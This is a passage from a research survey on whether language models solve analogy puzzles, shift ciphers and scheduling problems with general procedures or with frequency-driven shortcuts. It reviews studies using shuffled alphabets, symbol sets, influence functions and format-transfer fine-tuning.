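| Digit matrices, blank in a random place | 77.1 | – | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Digit matrices, symbols for digits | 70.4 | – | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| Stories, right answer listed first | 78 | – | – | 100 |
| Stories, right answer listed second | 78 | – | – | 72 |
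| Stories, right answer paraphrased | 70 | – | – | 72 |

The letter-string rows average results from the ordinary and altered alphabets, but the mix differs between people and models. The symbol alphabet accounted for 14% of the human answers to simple problems but only 2% of each model's, so the average probably understates the gap between people and models. The gap also narrows on the harder problems, where people do badly too.

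In the digit matrices, replacing digits with symbols made almost no difference to the models' scores, although a grid of symbols must be rarer in training data than a grid of digits. None of the rules in these problems depended on numerical order, so the solver only had to see which symbols were the same. Moving the blank, however, lowered both models' scores by about 33 points and slightly raised people's. Failure to find the blank can't explain GPT-4's drop, because the model located it in all nine positions when asked.

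One possible reason is that a blank in the bottom right corner comes at the end of the text, so a model can fill it by continuing the pattern, which is what it is trained to do. For a blank in the middle, the model has to use the text on both sides and then report the missing piece. If so, the model would depend on a familiar layout, however well it knows the symbols.

The story results are harder to interpret because there were only 18 problems. The task was to pick which of two stories had the same chain of causes as a third. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first and 13 when it came second. The order made no difference to people. Rewriting the correct story so that it no longer followed the original sentence by sentence lowered GPT-4's overall accuracy from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. Lewis and Mitchell don't claim that the difference between those two drops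 is real.

### Was it only counting?

In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025), Webb and colleagues proposed another explanation. Using the shuffled alphabet requires converting letters into positions by counting along a list, and language models of that period were known to count badly. GPT-4 might therefore have failed at counting while still being able to draw analogies.

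Webb and colleagues tested GPT-4 on problems that used Hodel and West's alphabet. It solved 21.7% of them when it answered directly. A version that could write and run Python code did about as well as people. It used code without being told to, and only to look up positions. When Webb and colleagues told this version not to run code, it solved 22.5%. GPT-4 did somewhat better when it reasoned in words before answering, but still worse than people and the version with code.

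One of the six kinds of problem, removing a repeated letter, doesn't require knowing the alphabet. A model that could solve only that kind would score about 17%, so 21.7% is only about five points better.

Whether a model does "about as well as people" also depends on which people it is compared with. The participants in this experiment, recruited online, got 51.5% right when the steps were two places long, while Hodel and West's students had kept scoring high on the same kind of problem. The preprint by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) describes 120 problems for the version with code, so the margin of error is roughly nine percentage points either way. When the model didn't give a definite answer, the researchers ran it again until it did.

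Lewis and Mitchell rejected the premise. For the problem b f z t → b f z n; p d i c → ?, in the same alphabet, GPT-4's code converts the letters to 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10; 21 22 23 24 → ?, gets 21 22 23 25, and translates that back into p d i s. But the problem can be solved without knowing that c is the 24th letter, by seeing that n comes right after t and then finding the letter right after c. They also had evidence that GPT-4 could do this, since it named the next letter in a reordered alphabet at least 99% of the time and the previous letter at least 93% of the time.

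That looks decisive against the counting explanation, but it covers only half of what the puzzle requires. GPT-4 could go from a letter and a relation to another letter. To solve the puzzle, it must first go the other way, from two letters to the relation between them, and here Webb and colleagues found that it was hopeless. Asked for the interval between two letters no more than two places apart in the shuffled alphabet, it was right 10.8% of the time. Someone who knew the range and guessed among its five values would get 20%. (The two groups used different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets, so the results are not strictly comparable.)

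So GPT-4 most likely failed to recognise that w follows k. Whether that is a failure of analogy depends on the theory. Structure mapping starts from relations that someone has already identified, so by that definition GPT-4 failed before the mapping began. Lewis and Mitchell define analogy more broadly, to include grasping what "next" means in an alphabet one has just been shown. Their definition is more useful for predicting what a model will do with a new format, because new formats rarely come with their relations already labelled.

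Some further controls could separate the two kinds of failure more cleanly than code does:

- Tell the model the relations in words: w comes right after k, and q comes right after r. All that remains is to match the last letter of one string with the last letter of the other. A model that still fails has a problem with mapping.
- Print a number next to every letter in the list. This removes the counting, though it also hands the model a familiar number puzzle.
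- Use problems in the same alphabet that don't depend on its order, such as x y y l k → x y l k. Failure here can't be due to counting.
- Score each letter separately. The answer t n j s changes the right position and leaves the rest alone, so the model has matched the two strings correctly and then used the wrong alphabet.

There is some evidence for the last two. GPT-3 held up on repeated letters in Hodel and West's test. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) scored small models letter by letter on three-letter strings in the ordinary alphabet. When the task was to move the first letter back, a Gemma model given two examples got the changed letter right 23.6% of the time and the unchanged last letter every time. The model had trouble producing the new letter even in a familiar alphabet. But copying a letter is easy, so a perfect score on the last letter is only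 weak evidence that the model understood the rule.

The version with code partly supports the original claim. GPT-4 had to represent the alphabet as a row of numbers without being told to, and Webb and colleagues argue that people reason by analogy in the same way, by turning a strange problem into a familiar one. That seems right, and copying from training data doesn't easily explain it. The result also fits the middle position from the first section, that the model uses a shared procedure but reads each format separately.

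However, the system that succeeded was GPT-4 with a Python interpreter. The disputed claim was about what GPT-3 could do by itself, so the new result doesn't resolve it. The procedure also worked on numbers, which are about as familiar as any format can be. Difficulty with counting doesn't explain all the remaining errors, because the version with code did less well at sorting and at replacing a letter out of place, and sorting is trivial once the letters are numbers. The model may have misread the rule in those cases, for instance as an instruction to swap two particular positions.

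### Children, Greek letters and symbols

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, made the puzzles easy enough for children. They gave five short problems in the Latin alphabet to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models, then gave the same five in Greek letters and in a made-up list of symbols. In one symbol problem, * @ becomes * %, and the solver has to change ~ $ in the same way. Since { follows $ in the list, the answer is ~ {.

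| | Latin, % right | Greek, % right | Symbols, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

All four models, which have since been superseded, scored within a couple of points of the children or higher on the Latin-letter problems, but well below them on the symbol problems. The children had no more practice with these symbols than the models did.

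To find out why, Stevenson and colleagues asked the models which symbol came one or two places before or after another, a test that bears directly on the counting dispute. Claude 3.5 did this well in all three alphabets, although its analogy score fell from 68% to 46%. GPT-4o could do it in Greek as well as in Latin, yet its score fell 22 points on the Greek analogies. Trouble finding neighbouring symbols therefore can't fully explain the lower scores of those two models. It may fully explain the result for Llama 3.1, which had trouble with neighbours only in the symbol list, where its analogy score also dropped sharply.

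Another test used one rule at a time. The models could easily repeat a letter in any alphabet, but in the symbol list they struggled to move backwards or skip a place. Each model also made a mistake that no child or adult made, copying the new letter from the example in 5% to 21% of its answers, like t n j w in the puzzle above. Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the models lack a flexible notion of an alphabet as an ordered list that they could apply to any set of symbols.

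An important limit on that conclusion is that the models could produce at most ten tokens, so they had to answer at once, while people could look back at the list as often as they liked. It probably matters less that the models read the Greek letters as words ("alpha", "beta") and got a worked example that people did not. Both people and models saw the alphabets in the same order with the same five rules, so both could have learned from the Latin round.

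### From meanings to strings

*LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles that pair words with strings of characters, rather than puzzles based on an alphabet. The solver has to work out which part of a word's meaning determines the string. For example, a horse is four asterisks, an ant is six exclamation marks and a chicken is two exclamation marks. A human is then two asterisks, because the number of characters gives the number of legs and the asterisk marks a mammal. Such puzzles are unlikely to be in any training set.

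Claude 3, one of the best models of the time, showed no significant difference from university students on any of the four kinds of puzzle that depended on such properties. GPT-4 matched the students when the string depended only on a category, giving the expected answer about 70% of the time, but dropped to between 20% and 30% when it had to get the number of characters right. It failed even a simple check in which the number had nothing to do with a word's meaning. This supports Webb and colleagues, since GPT-4 could find an abstract rule but still fail to count.

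Other results don't fit the counting explanation. In a simpler set of puzzles, "square" might become C C C, "rectangle" c c c and "circle" C C, so that "oval" should become c c. Changing the order of the examples hardly affected people but clearly lowered the scores of Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. When the words were random, people mostly ignored them and continued the pattern of the strings. Their score fell by about 15 points, compared with about 50 for Claude 3 and 60 for GPT-4. Both models completed the strings well when there were no words, so they could do the procedure, and the irrelevant words disrupted it. The human groups were small, with only eight people in the main random-word condition, but the difference was large.

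### Models that reason before answering

Most of these experiments asked models to answer immediately. Newer models usually write out a chain of reasoning first, and they have changed the picture considerably. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five recent models 1,200 problems each from Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet test:

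| Model | Steps of one, % right | Steps of two, % right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

Four of the five models beat the 51.5% that people scored with steps of two, and GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes. Even at low effort, it got 89.3% with steps of one. Long and colleagues do not report giving the models any code to run. If the models had none, GPT-5.4 solved in words what GPT-4 had needed Python to solve, which weakens the objection that success came from an outside tool. Either way, the earlier failures don't reflect a permanent limit of language models.

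Accuracy varied widely between kinds of problem, which the averages don't show. With steps of two, Kimi-K3 got 48% right when it had to replace a letter that was out of place, and about 93% on the other five kinds of problem. Qwen3.8-27B got 3% on the replacement problems and about 75% on the others. In replacement problems the order of the whole string matters, and the solver has to find the misplaced letter before working out what should be there. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had its worst result, 30%, on sorting. A model that had mastered the alphabet as an ordered list ought to manage both replacement and sorting, so the weaker models may have a set of partial methods.

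Two features of the design limit what one can infer even from GPT-5.4's near-perfect score. First, the study didn't include the ordinary alphabet for comparison, so it can't measure how much the shuffled one lowers any model's score. Second, Hodel and West published this shuffled alphabet with their code in 2023, so a model trained since then may well have seen it. That doesn't mean the model memorised the answers to hundreds of problems, but a new random alphabet for each problem would have been a better test and very easy to generate.

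The coloured-grid puzzles in ConceptARC raise similar questions. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models of 2025 on 480 of these puzzles, once as text with a digit for each colour and once as images. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles as text, more than the 73.0% that people solved from images. From images, o3 solved 5.6% without Python and 29.2% with it.

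Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule in words. In one puzzle, the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This happened to fit the examples, but the numbers were arbitrary, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The models stated unintended rules like this much more often than people did. With images, the models often described the right rule but failed to produce the correct grid. Scores can therefore overstate how well a model has grasped the structure in the familiar format and understate it in the unfamiliar one.

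Memorised puzzles are less of a worry in *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), which introduced 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best open model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids, but no model solved all ten grids on even 24% of the puzzles. If a model either applied the right rule faultlessly or missed it completely, the two percentages would be the same. If Qwen's successes were scattered at random across the grids, it would solve all ten about 1% of the time. The results fall between these two cases, so the models often have a rule that works on only some grids, or they make mistakes in applying it.

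### What else a new alphabet changes

Shuffling the alphabet makes a puzzle rarer, but it also changes several other things. Most obviously, the solver has to find the letter order in the prompt instead of recalling it. A model that looks things up unreliably will lose accuracy even if rarity itself has no effect on it.

The usual alphabetical order can also interfere. A model has seen s follow r many times, but a prompt with a reordered alphabet may require q instead. This should matter less for symbols, which have no usual order. The models tested by Lewis and Mitchell and by Stevenson and colleagues did worse on symbols than on letters, so interference can't be their main problem, though it may add to it. Counting how often a model gives the answer that would be right in the ordinary alphabet would show how much interference contributes.

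Symbols pose an additional problem because a model may split or join them into tokens in ways that hide where one symbol ends and the next begins. Stevenson and colleagues found that a prompt with square brackets around each string worked well for letters but did worse with symbols, presumably because brackets are symbols too.

The new alphabet also affects which answer is reasonable. When a b c d becomes a b c e, the familiar order makes "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet" the obvious rule. When x y l k becomes x y l w, "change the last letter to w" is arguably simpler, since it doesn't require looking at the new alphabet. Some answers scored as errors are therefore sensible responses to a more ambiguous question. Webb and colleagues found that 38% of the errors GPT-4 made when it could run code followed a valid alternative rule, and Lewis and Mitchell found almost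 the same share, 39%, among people's errors.

All these studies assume differences in frequency without measuring them. It is safe to say that the ordinary alphabet is more common than a shuffled one, but it is much less clear how familiar GPT-4o was with puzzles in Greek letters, or whether a list of keyboard symbols is rarer than an alphabet with two letters exchanged.

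## How far success follows frequency in the training data

A few open models have public training text, so researchers can count how often a number or word appears in it. OpenAI keeps GPT-4's training text secret, so researchers count in a large public sample of web pages instead. These studies leave little doubt that models do better on what is common, but the reason is much less clear. A model may know only the common cases and lack a general procedure, or it may have a general procedure that fails more often on rare cases.

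### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J-6B, a small open model trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text. They counted how often each whole number appears in the Pile and had the model multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. They defined the performance gap as the accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers minus the accuracy on the least frequent tenth. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model solved 35.9% of the multiplications, and the gap was 77.6 points. It therefore solved at most 22.4% of the problems with the rarest numbers, although even these numbers appear in the Pile millions of times. For addition, the model solved 88.2% of the problems, and the gap was 16.8 points.

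Razeghi and colleagues argued that a model that had learned arithmetic would do about equally well with 23 and 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on those two numbers differed by more than 20 points. The most frequent numbers also tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87, so comparing frequent numbers with rare ones confounds frequency with difficulty. The accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers nearly vanished when the model converted decades into years, which only requires adding a zero. Frequency seems to matter most when the calculation is hard enough for the model to make mistakes.

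In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of a number's frequency from that of its size in a simpler task, counting the letters or words in a list. They chose numbers at least twice as common in web text as their near neighbours and used those neighbours as the rare answers, so that both groups had the same average size. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much more accurate when the right count was a common number. Frequency therefore has some effect of its own, at least on the answers a model produces.

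### One cipher with 25 shifts

The best-known test in this line of work uses shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet and start again at a after z. If a is 0 and z is 25, the decoding rule for a shift of k is

message letter = cipher letter − k, adding 26 if the result is negative.

With a shift of 13, "salad" becomes "fnynq". Decoding it goes like this:

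| Cipher letter | f | n | y | n | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 5 | 13 | 24 | 13 | 16 |
| Minus 13 | −8, so 18 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Message letter | s | a | l | a | d |

With a shift of 2, the same word is "ucncf", and the positions 20, 2, 13, 2 and 5 become 18, 0, 11, 0 and 3. The rule is the same and, if anything, easier to apply, because no letter runs past the end of the alphabet. But a shift of 13 is about 60 times as common as a shift of 2 in C4, a public collection of web text. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions in online forums.

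McCoy and colleagues encoded 100 sentences from a news site with each of the 25 shifts. They told the models the shift and gave one example, but did not prompt them to write out any steps. In another test, they kept the shift at 13 and made the messages improbable by swapping in unlikely words and shuffling the order.

| Shift | Message | GPT-4, % right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | News sentence | 82 |
| 3 | News sentence | 76 |
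| 13 | News sentence | 51 |
| 2 | News sentence | 2 |
| Any other | News sentence | under 3 |
| 13 | Unlikely words in shuffled order | 13 |

Accuracy does not follow the counts exactly, since 13 is by far the most common shift but has only the third-highest accuracy. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this may be because GPT-4's training text differs from C4. Accuracy is also much lower for a shift of 2 than for a shift of 1 or 3. Difficulty does not explain this drop, because a shift of 2 is a shift of 1 applied twice and should not be so much harder than the other two.

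Even so, GPT-4 could have had a procedure for the rare shifts and still scored 2%, because the test counted a sentence as right only if the whole sentence was right. If a model decodes each letter correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a 40-letter sentence right with probability p⁴⁰. That is 67% for p = 0.99, 13% for p = 0.95, and about 2% for p = 0.91.

GPT-4's wrong answers are more informative than its score. With a shift of 13, its answers were on average 3.4 single-character edits away from the right sentence. With a shift of 10, the average was 68.4, and one answer was the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" soliloquy. Careless application of the rule would not explain an answer like that. When GPT-4 had to answer directly, it seems to have had a fairly good procedure for a shift of 13 but no usable one for a shift of 10.

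Their sorting test is less clear. GPT-4 correctly sorted 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. For lists of numbers, whose two orders are about equally common, it scored 82% ascending and 80% descending, so it had no general trouble with descending order. But reverse order may be harder for words regardless of frequency, since few people can recite the alphabet backwards.

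### Why a probable answer wins

The effect of improbable messages has a simple explanation that does not require separate procedures. McCoy and colleagues describe it with Bayes' rule:

P(message | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | message) × P(message)

The first factor on the right is how well a message fits the cipher text, and the second is how likely the message is in ordinary language. An exact decoder sets the first factor to zero for every message except the right one, so the second factor makes no difference. A decoder with any uncertainty will be biased towards common phrases.

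One test sentence was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". With a shift of 13, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja", so only the last letter distinguishes them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's decoding of that letter favours "owl" by 0.9 to 0.1, but that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their". Multiplying these gives a weight of 0.9 for "owl" and 100 for "own", so "own" has a probability of more than 99%. Such a model would apply the right procedure fairly accurately and still get nearly every sentence of this kind wrong.

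A frequency effect doesn't rule out a shared procedure, because the model may use the same procedure for every input and apply it less reliably to rare ones.

### The same model with its steps written out

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4 to decode seven-letter words encoded by shifting the alphabet, using every shift from 1 to 25. GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts when it answered directly, but averaged 32% when prompted to write out the decoding letter by letter.

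Those results suggest that GPT-4 was following a procedure. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered as it approached 25, which makes sense because going back 25 places is the same as going forward one. With shifts of 20 to 23, many of the wrong letters were the ones GPT-4 would get by moving the right number of places in the wrong direction. Memorised answers would not produce such errors. But accuracy also spiked at 13, the shift that takes the most steps, and was much higher for common words than for nonsense such as "xcbrouw". In a regression, the shift's frequency in C4, the number of steps and the probability of the answer each had a separate effect.

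For shifts of 4 and 13, Prabhakar and colleagues counted how often the written steps and the final answer were right. There were 100 words in each row:

| Shift | Word | All steps right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Common | 26 | 53 |
| 13 | Common | 16 | 70 |
| 4 | Nonsense | 21 | 8 |
| 13 | Nonsense | 16 | 26 |

GPT-4's steps were hardly better for common words than for nonsense, and no better for the common shift than for the rare one. Only its final answers were better for familiar material. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that with a shift of 13 the model can also recall the word directly from the cipher text, which lets it recover from mistakes in its steps. The counts are small and cover only two shifts, but GPT-4 seems to have combined an unreliable procedure that worked for any shift with a memorised shortcut for a shift of 13.

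GPT-4 also did an isomorphic task in which numbers replaced the letters, and its accuracy was nearly perfect. It could therefore do the shifting but had trouble doing it with letters. The number version also removes familiar words that might bias the answer. GPT-4 needed to write out the steps, because when the prompt told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead, it did about as badly as when it answered directly. The procedure therefore looks absent when the model can't write down its intermediate results, and merely unreliable when it can.

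### What remains in reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the earlier tests on it. The difference in scores between the original common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. But o1 scored so high that any remaining difference would have been hard to see, so they made two of the tasks harder. When sorting words that all began with i, o1 again did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. In the cipher test, a shift of 13 was no easier than a shift of 12 for probable messages, but it was easier for less probable ones.

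o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a rarer task, with 99.9%, but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. A model can therefore be about as accurate on a rare task as on a common one while using more tokens, a difference that accuracy scores don't measure.

The effect of improbable answers did not shrink from GPT-4 to o1. On ciphers, o1's accuracy fell from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable, a difference of 45 points. The difference for GPT-4 was 38 points, though its accuracy was much lower overall. The training that made o1 better at rare tasks did not remove its bias toward likely sentences.

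o1-preview is now two years old, and there is less evidence on newer models. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), prompts that spelled out a strategy for decoding helped most on the less common shifts, possibly because they explained what to do at the end of the alphabet. They also helped some weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini at low effort. If an explanation recovers part of the loss, then at least that part did not come from a missing ability to shift letters. And as the last section described, GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes in a shuffled alphabet.

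More recent models still fail when a simple procedure goes on for long enough. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked more than 100 model versions to count repeated symbols in increasingly long lists. Each model counted exactly up to some limit and then suddenly gave answers that were far off, often round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. Bayes' rule would predict these round numbers from a model that has lost count, because it can then rely only on how common each number is. Reasoning versions used several times as many tokens but gained little, and some did worse.

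Dai and Fan's conclusion that the models only appear to follow a rule seems too strong, since a procedure that works up to a limit is still a procedure, and people lose count too. A better argument against the idea that the models use one general counter is that the limit moved for several models when the researchers changed the symbol or the separator, sometimes with little change in the number of tokens.

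### Rare words in the same grammar

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tests whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, a much more ordinary use of language than ciphers. It builds on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. White and Arase rebuilt all 67 types of pair with nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency bands, with 1,000 pairs of each type per band. A typical word in the most frequent band is about 160 times as common as one in the rarest band.

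Rare words made the sentences much less probable for every model, but hardly affected which sentence the models chose. Seven base models, which had not been trained as chatbots, averaged 77.5% accuracy with common words and 76.0% with the rarest. Guessing would give 50%. The drop in accuracy ranged from 0.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B to 2.6 for Gemma-4-31B.

The average hides large differences between constructions. The figures below come from six of the base models, which White and Arase asked outright whether each sentence was acceptable:

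| What the model has to judge | Common words, % right | Change with the rarest words, points |
|---|---|---|
| Which noun "himself" or "herself" refers to | 90.5 | −17.9 |
| Whether a verb can be passive | 91.4 | −15.1 |
| Whether a verb can drop its object | 87.0 | −14.4 |
| Whether "himself" or "herself" fits the noun's gender | 97.9 | −8.5 |
| Whether a verb agrees with its subject across a relative clause | 82.3 | +5.0 |

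Rare words lower accuracy on constructions that depend on knowing something about a particular word. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because only "readjust" takes an object. Someone who doesn't know the verb "flounce" cannot judge the second sentence, however well they know the passive. Accuracy on agreement does not fall with rare words, because their endings show whether they are singular or plural. It may even improve, since a common word like "bags" can mislead by being either a noun or a verb.

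Low frequency can therefore reduce accuracy even if the model applies the rule perfectly, because the rule needs a fact the model never learned. People show the same effect. On eight constructions where the models' accuracy had declined, three native speakers chose the right sentence 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with the rarest, excluding pairs they could not decide. On three constructions where the models' accuracy had held steady, the speakers stayed near 98%. Some of the generated pairs were unclear, and excluding those that people's judgments did not support reduced the models' drop in accuracy on the declining constructions from 6.7 points to 4.2.

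White and Arase took their frequencies from general estimates of English usage, not from the models' training data. How much accuracy fell also depended on the method. For dropped objects, it fell by only 1.6 points when they compared sentence probabilities, though accuracy with common words was already much lower.

### Tracing answers back to documents

The studies so far relate success to counts. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents behind particular answers. The ideal experiment would remove one document, train the model again and see how much less likely the answer became. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so they estimated the result with influence functions:

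influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here f is the log-probability of the model's answer, and L(x) is the model's prediction error on the document. ∇ is the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter. H describes how the overall training error curves around the current parameters, and so how far extra weight on one document would move them. A document has high influence if learning more from it would also make the answer more likely. In a check on a fine-tuned model, removing the most influential documents and retraining hurt accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random.

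Ruis and colleagues ranked five million documents for two models made by Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, or simple equations.

The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. A search of part of the sample found intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents that had not ranked near the top, so the low figures for reasoning were not simply due to answers missing from the sample.

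The documents that ranked highly for reasoning often showed how to do the calculation. For the slope questions, the top 100 included a formula or a program for computing slopes in 16 of 20 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function for the equation of a line. The questions and answers used ordinary words and arithmetic, so code in the training data appears to have helped the models solve problems in another format. This is more relevant than any of the frequency counts to whether the models use a shared procedure across formats.

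The strongest evidence against retrieval is that documents influenced different questions of the same type in similar ways. Ruis and colleagues found this correlation for three of the four combinations of task and model, but not for most factual questions. Documents that teach a model how to compute slopes should help with every slope question, whereas a document that only supplies the slope between two particular points would not help with two other points. Similar wording does not explain the correlation, because questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning mostly showed none. Some of the correlation did seem to come from the layout of the written steps.

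Ruis and colleagues sampled only a small part of the training data, and they acknowledge that the documents that mattered most may lie outside the sample. In that case, the models might rely on rare documents that contain the answers. The researchers consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the relevance of the documents they found supports that view. Their method also held the models' attention layers fixed and covered only problems the models could usually solve, so it cannot show that the models would handle unusual problems in the same way.

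### What would count against a shared procedure

Direct evidence from small models shows that the same mechanism can handle common and rare inputs. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of unrelated words followed by the start of the same series, which the models had to continue. Earlier work had found that models copy rare words less accurately, although the task is the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched five models for the circuit, a set of components and connections that is enough to do the task, separately for words from four frequency bands.

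The circuits looked different, but they also worked on words from the other bands. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. The test could also detect real differences, since it found two separate mechanisms in small models trained to copy on one cue and answer from memory on another. However, copying is one of the simplest procedures, and the largest of the five models had only 1.4 billion parameters.

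Some patterns would be much harder to reconcile with a shared procedure than lower accuracy on rare inputs is:

- The errors on rare inputs have nothing to do with the right answer, even when the model writes out its steps. GPT-4's quotation from *Hamlet* meets the first condition, but its letter-by-letter decoding shows that the second fails.
- Longer problems are no harder than short ones as long as they are common, and short ones fail if they are rare. GPT-4's success with a shift of 13 fits this, but its results on the other shifts do not.
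- Accuracy on rare inputs stays low when the prompt supplies what the model might be missing, such as the position of each letter or the fact that a verb takes no object.
- The model decodes familiar messages in a common shift but not random strings in the same shift. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) provides material for this comparison, with several shifts applied to both ordinary words and nonsense.

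Researchers would also need to know how strongly a model favours particular shifts before it processes the message. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure this. The method uses random letters as the message. These fit all 26 possible shifts (including zero) equally well, so any preference must come from the model.

Training would test this more directly. If a model has a separate skill for each shift, training it on a shift of 10 should barely improve its performance on a shift of 11, but if it has one unreliable procedure, training on either shift should improve both.

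## Training on one format and testing on another

A researcher who trains a model on one format knows what it has just practised and can test whether it also improves in other formats. Lin and colleagues did this with scheduling problems like the salad problem. Training on graphs or code did not reliably help their models with prose. But a small model trained on graphs and then on prose did better than one trained for the same number of steps on prose alone.

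### One training set in three versions

The schedules come from AsyncHow, a collection of everyday tasks with steps, durations and ordering constraints. Lin and colleagues wrote each schedule in the three formats used in the salad example. They used 1,364 problems for training and 225 for testing, and balanced the two sets by complexity.

The three versions have the same answer but require slightly different work. The graph and code prompts both mention the longest path, whereas a solver reading the prose has to realise that the shortest possible time is the length of that path. The code prompt also gives every duration in minutes, so the solver never has to convert units. Training on graphs or code therefore leaves out some of the steps needed to solve the prose problems.

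Lin and colleagues trained eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Olmo 2 families. Each model practised one format and then took the test in all three. The researchers compared three kinds of supervised fine-tuning with GRPO:

- In plain fine-tuning, the model learns to give the final answer without any working.
- In distillation, it imitates a larger model's solutions, after the researchers have thrown out those with wrong answers.
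- In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), it writes its own solutions and trains on the ones that reach the right answer, over ten rounds.
- In GRPO, it writes 16 solutions to each problem. A right answer in the required form earns 1 and anything else earns 0, and training makes the solutions that beat the group's average more likely.

To decide whether a model had improved on a format, they used McNemar's test, which looks only at the problems whose result changed. If b problems went from wrong to right and c went from right to wrong, the statistic is

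(b − c)² / (b + c),

and chance alone would push it above 3.84 about 5% of the time. Suppose training fixes 40 of the 225 problems and breaks 20. The statistic is 400/60 = 6.7, a significant gain. If training fixes 25 and breaks 14, it is 121/39 = 3.1, which is not significant even though accuracy has risen by almost five points. A test set of this size can miss modest transfer.

### Little of the training reached prose

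Training gave the models a strong advantage in the format they trained on, but their accuracy often collapsed in the other two. Even where transfer was statistically significant, it was weak. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on graphs with STaR was far less accurate in other formats than on graphs. GRPO gave the best results in the training format, but its lead over the other methods shrank in the other formats. Distillation sometimes reduced accuracy in another format, as when training on code made the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model worse at graphs. Larger models did not transfer noticeably better than smaller ones.

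In another experiment, Qwen models were trained on only the 802 simplest problems and tested on harder ones in the same format. Every method except plain fine-tuning raised accuracy on these, so the models had not simply memorised schedules. What they learned transferred more easily to larger schedules than to a different format.

Lin and colleagues found a similar gap in mathematics and physics. They gave the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model 20 steps of GRPO on either prose or Python versions of the problems, and tested it on 200 problems of each kind:

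| Trained on | Maths, prose, % right | Maths, Python, % right | Physics, prose, % right | Physics, Python, % right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, prose | 40.5 | 48.5 | 15.5 | 46.0 |
| Maths, Python | 24.0 | 58.5 | 18.0 | 42.5 |
| Physics, prose | 27.5 | 31.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 |
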